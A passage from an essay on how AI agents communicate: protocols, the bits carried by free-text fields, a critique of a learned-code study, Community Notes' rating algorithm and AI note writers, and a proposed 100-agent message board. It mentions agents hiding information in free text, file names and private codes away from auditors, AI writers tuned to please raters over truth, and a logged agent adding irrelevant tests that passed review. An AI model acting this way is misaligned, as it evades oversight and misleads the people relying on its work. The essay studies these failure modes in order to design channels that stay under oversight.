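A protocol can also restrict the form of a message. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency developed an early example, KQML, in the 1990s, and FIPA-ACL followed soon after. Each message in these languages has an explicit type, such as a request, a proposal or a statement of fact, and separate fields for the sender, receiver and content. IBM's *What is AI agent communication?* still calls them the two dominant protocols, but the survey it cites dates from 1999. IBM also notes that agents built on language models often use ordinary language.

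The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, suits such agents better. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task and track it through stages such as "working", "input required" and "completed". Messages can contain text, files or structured data, and agents don't have to reveal their memory or tools to each other.

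These protocols restrict what agents can express only where a field has a fixed list of options. A message with just two fields, a type with 20 options and a priority with five, can take 100 forms and carries at most 6.6 bits. A free-text field of 200 tokens can add up to about 3,100 bits, and agents can write almost anything in it. Identifiers that agents choose themselves are also free text, as the directory names in OpenAI's store showed.

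A message's type doesn't guarantee that its content is true. Under FIPA-ACL, an agent that asserts something as fact is supposed to believe it, but the software can't inspect the agent's beliefs. A2A leaves developers to decide how often agents may send messages and who should verify their claims.

Formats are more useful for preventing omissions. For example, software could reject any handover without an email address. But someone has to know in advance that the address will matter, so a required field has the same weakness as other rules about content.

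### Where the claim of a 50% loss comes from

Imposing a format might also make agents worse at their work. In the blog post *Your AI Agents Perform 50% Worse*, Kuro makes this claim about agents whose developers tell them how to talk. The 50% figure comes from an experiment in Di Zhang's *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), which used small neural networks rather than language models.

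Two agents started in corners of a five-by-five grid and had to stand on a treasure at the same time. Each could see its own position and the treasure, but not its partner. Each sent one of four symbols at every step. In one condition the agents learned what the symbols meant, and in the other a fixed rule chose the symbol from the sender's direction relative to the treasure. Over the last 100 of 500 training games, the agents that learned the meanings needed 28.7 steps on average, and those with the fixed rule needed 43.2.

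The fixed rule took 50.5% more steps than the learned code. Zhang concludes that the learned code took 50.5% fewer steps, but the reduction is actually 33.6%.

A larger problem is that the agents didn't need to communicate. Both could see the treasure, so each could have walked to it and waited for the other. No square is more than eight steps from a corner, and even with one move in ten chosen at random, this should take far fewer than 28.7 steps. Neither pair had learned the task well. The gap may therefore reflect how quickly the networks learned to use their inputs, rather than which code was better. A run without messages would help settle this, but Zhang reports none. The paper also gives the entropy of the learned code as 2.6 bits, although four symbols can carry at most 2 bits.

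Kuro acknowledges that the task is trivial and the fixed rule crude, but still recommends letting agents choose their own format while people audit it. A learned code would be harder to audit than the fixed rule, though. A classifier trained to recognise an agent's situation from its symbols was right 58% of the time with the learned code and 100% with the fixed rule.

By contrast, Chauhan and Bera's robot arms succeeded far more often with an engineered code than with one they had to develop. Codes that agents develop can also be easy to read. In *Learning to cooperate* (Kajić, Aygün and Precup, 2020), agents trained to navigate similar grids developed symbols for places and directions, such as "left" or "upper left room". So whether a code was engineered or developed by agents doesn't determine how well it works or whether people can understand it.

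### A diversity requirement in daily use

Community Notes, on the social network X, shows how a diversity requirement can work at scale. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

An earlier version of the system required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", according to Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which describes the method that replaced it. A large group of like-minded raters could meet that requirement alone. The newer method predicts each rating as

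predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor.

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The rater intercept is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The two factors represent viewpoint. A rater tends to like a note if the factors have the same sign and dislike it if they have opposite signs. The software infers raters' factors from how they have rated other notes, so nobody labels raters as left or right.

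A note's intercept is the support that remains after accounting for generous raters and shared viewpoints. X typically shows a note when its intercept is above 0.40, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

For example, suppose 16 of 18 raters have a factor of −1 and the other two have a factor of +1. The overall mean is 0.3, and the raters' intercepts are 0 because they are neither generous nor harsh.

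| | Ratings from the 16 | Ratings from the two | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 helpful | 2 not helpful | 0.89 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 12 helpful, 4 not helpful | 1 helpful, 1 somewhat helpful | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

Note A has more support, and its 89% helpful ratings would have passed the old rule. But the model attributes much of that support to viewpoint, predicting 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the large group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one. Adding more raters from the large group would not raise Note A's intercept of 0.2. Both groups rated Note B 0.75 on average, so viewpoint explains none of its support and its intercept is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

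The system is also cautious when there are few ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) gives a simple version of the estimate:

note intercept = sum of (rating − parts explained by rater and viewpoint) / (number of ratings + λ)

With λ = 2, Note B's intercept becomes 18 × 0.45 / 20 = 0.405, just enough for X to show it. With half as many ratings and the same average, the intercept would be 0.37, and X would not show the note yet. The real system also shrinks the factors and estimates everything together, so its numbers would differ.

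Wojcik and colleagues found that, compared with the old rule, the method more often chose notes that people of different political affiliations considered helpful. People who saw the chosen notes were also less likely to share the posts.

But in the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues analysed, only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had the status needed for X to show them, even though about 60% of ratings were "helpful". Another 88.1% were waiting for more ratings. A diversity requirement can therefore hold back many useful messages just because too few people with different views have rated them.

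### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X has let developers submit AI-written notes since July 2025. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counts 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. X showed the AI notes at more than double the rate of human notes.

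*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test with one AI writer, found the opposite. The AI's notes reached the required status 13.07% of the time, compared with 18.02% for human notes. The AI was at a disadvantage because its notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. It still did better than 84.7% of individual human writers, so a minority of successful writers probably raised the human average.

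AI notes mostly seem to supplement the notes people write. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers helped the number of notes shown grow by 86%, mostly on posts where no person had proposed one.

Community Notes requires diversity among raters but not among writers. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If those accounts run on similar models, they may overlook the same facts or avoid the same subjects. Raters can reject bad notes, but they can't make up for missing ones. Developers can also train AI writers on past ratings, which teaches them to write what raters will accept, even though that may not always be true.

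The system also places raters on a single axis, so it might fail to distinguish two groups that disagree about vaccines but have similar views on most other subjects. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one axis "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as its data grow.

Coordinated accounts can also create the appearance of broad agreement. Selvam and colleagues estimate that fewer than ten ratings could push past the threshold up to 10.7% of notes that had below-median scores and at least ten existing ratings. They examined only the core formula, without X's other protections. Several of them work on Community Notes, and they report that X has since added defences against such manipulation.

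### A board for 100 agents

A message board for AI agents could combine several of these settings. In the following design, which nobody has tested, 100 agents built on several models work on related tasks. The numbers are only a starting point.

| Setting | Intended effect | Likely side effect | Measurement that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per post | Agents select what matters | They drop conditions and evidence, or split a text over several posts | Readers act more often on claims whose conditions the author left out |
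| Five posts a day per agent | Less repetition, and no agent dominates | Agents save posts for later and never use them | More facts that others needed stay in private notes |
| Expiry after 24 hours | Outdated claims disappear | Agents solve the same problem again | Repeated work rises, or reposts keep outdated claims in use |
| Ten random readers per post | Errors spread slowly and no agent becomes a hub | Warnings arrive late | Most agents learn of a planted warning too late to act on it |
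| Readable text with a glossary | People can check the posts | Posts get longer, and private codes move elsewhere | People given only the posts misjudge what they mean |
| Confirmation by a different model | One model's errors and habits don't spread | Posts wait for approval, and true but unusual reports fail | Confirming agents approve planted errors about as often as true claims |

The limits on length, number and audience also reduce how much each agent has to read. At most 500 posts appear each day, and each has ten readers, so an agent reads about 50 posts a day, or up to 5,000 tokens. If every post went to everyone, an agent would have to read nearly 50,000 tokens.

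An important warning could still spread quickly. If every reader reposts it immediately, about 69 of the 100 agents know about it after two rounds and almost all after three. But each round has to wait for confirmation, so an agent that is slow to confirm could delay a warning more than the small audience does. Agents with equal authority can also get stuck waiting for one another, which Liu and colleagues found to be a typical failure of decentralised teams.

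Confirmation by a second model is the channel setting most likely to separate good posts from bad ones. Suppose readers repost 20% of what they see and each post has ten readers, so it leads to two reposts on average. If the confirming model rejects 80% of false posts and 10% of true ones, the average falls to 0.4 for false posts and 1.8 for true ones. False posts then die out while true ones keep spreading. But if both models believe a false claim, the average for that claim stays at 2.

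*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* leaves this problem out of its error bound by assuming that the checker is equally likely to catch every error. Real checkers can be much worse. In one log that Liu and colleagues describe, a reviewer asked for tests of interrupted file transfers, the tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them.

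Models with different names or developers may still make the same mistakes. The board could instead follow Community Notes and choose confirming agents whose past judgements have often differed from those of the author's model. These agents would also need a good record on claims that people have checked, because a model that judges at random would often disagree too.

To find out which settings matter, developers could run the board with all six on, then with each switched off in turn. Each of these seven conditions needs several runs with the same agents, tasks and instructions. In every run, developers could plant a harmless false claim and a useful warning. If a setting slows both equally, it reduces traffic without favouring the useful message. Developers would also have to search every other place where the agents can write, because a false claim that disappears from the board may still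 be spreading through file names.
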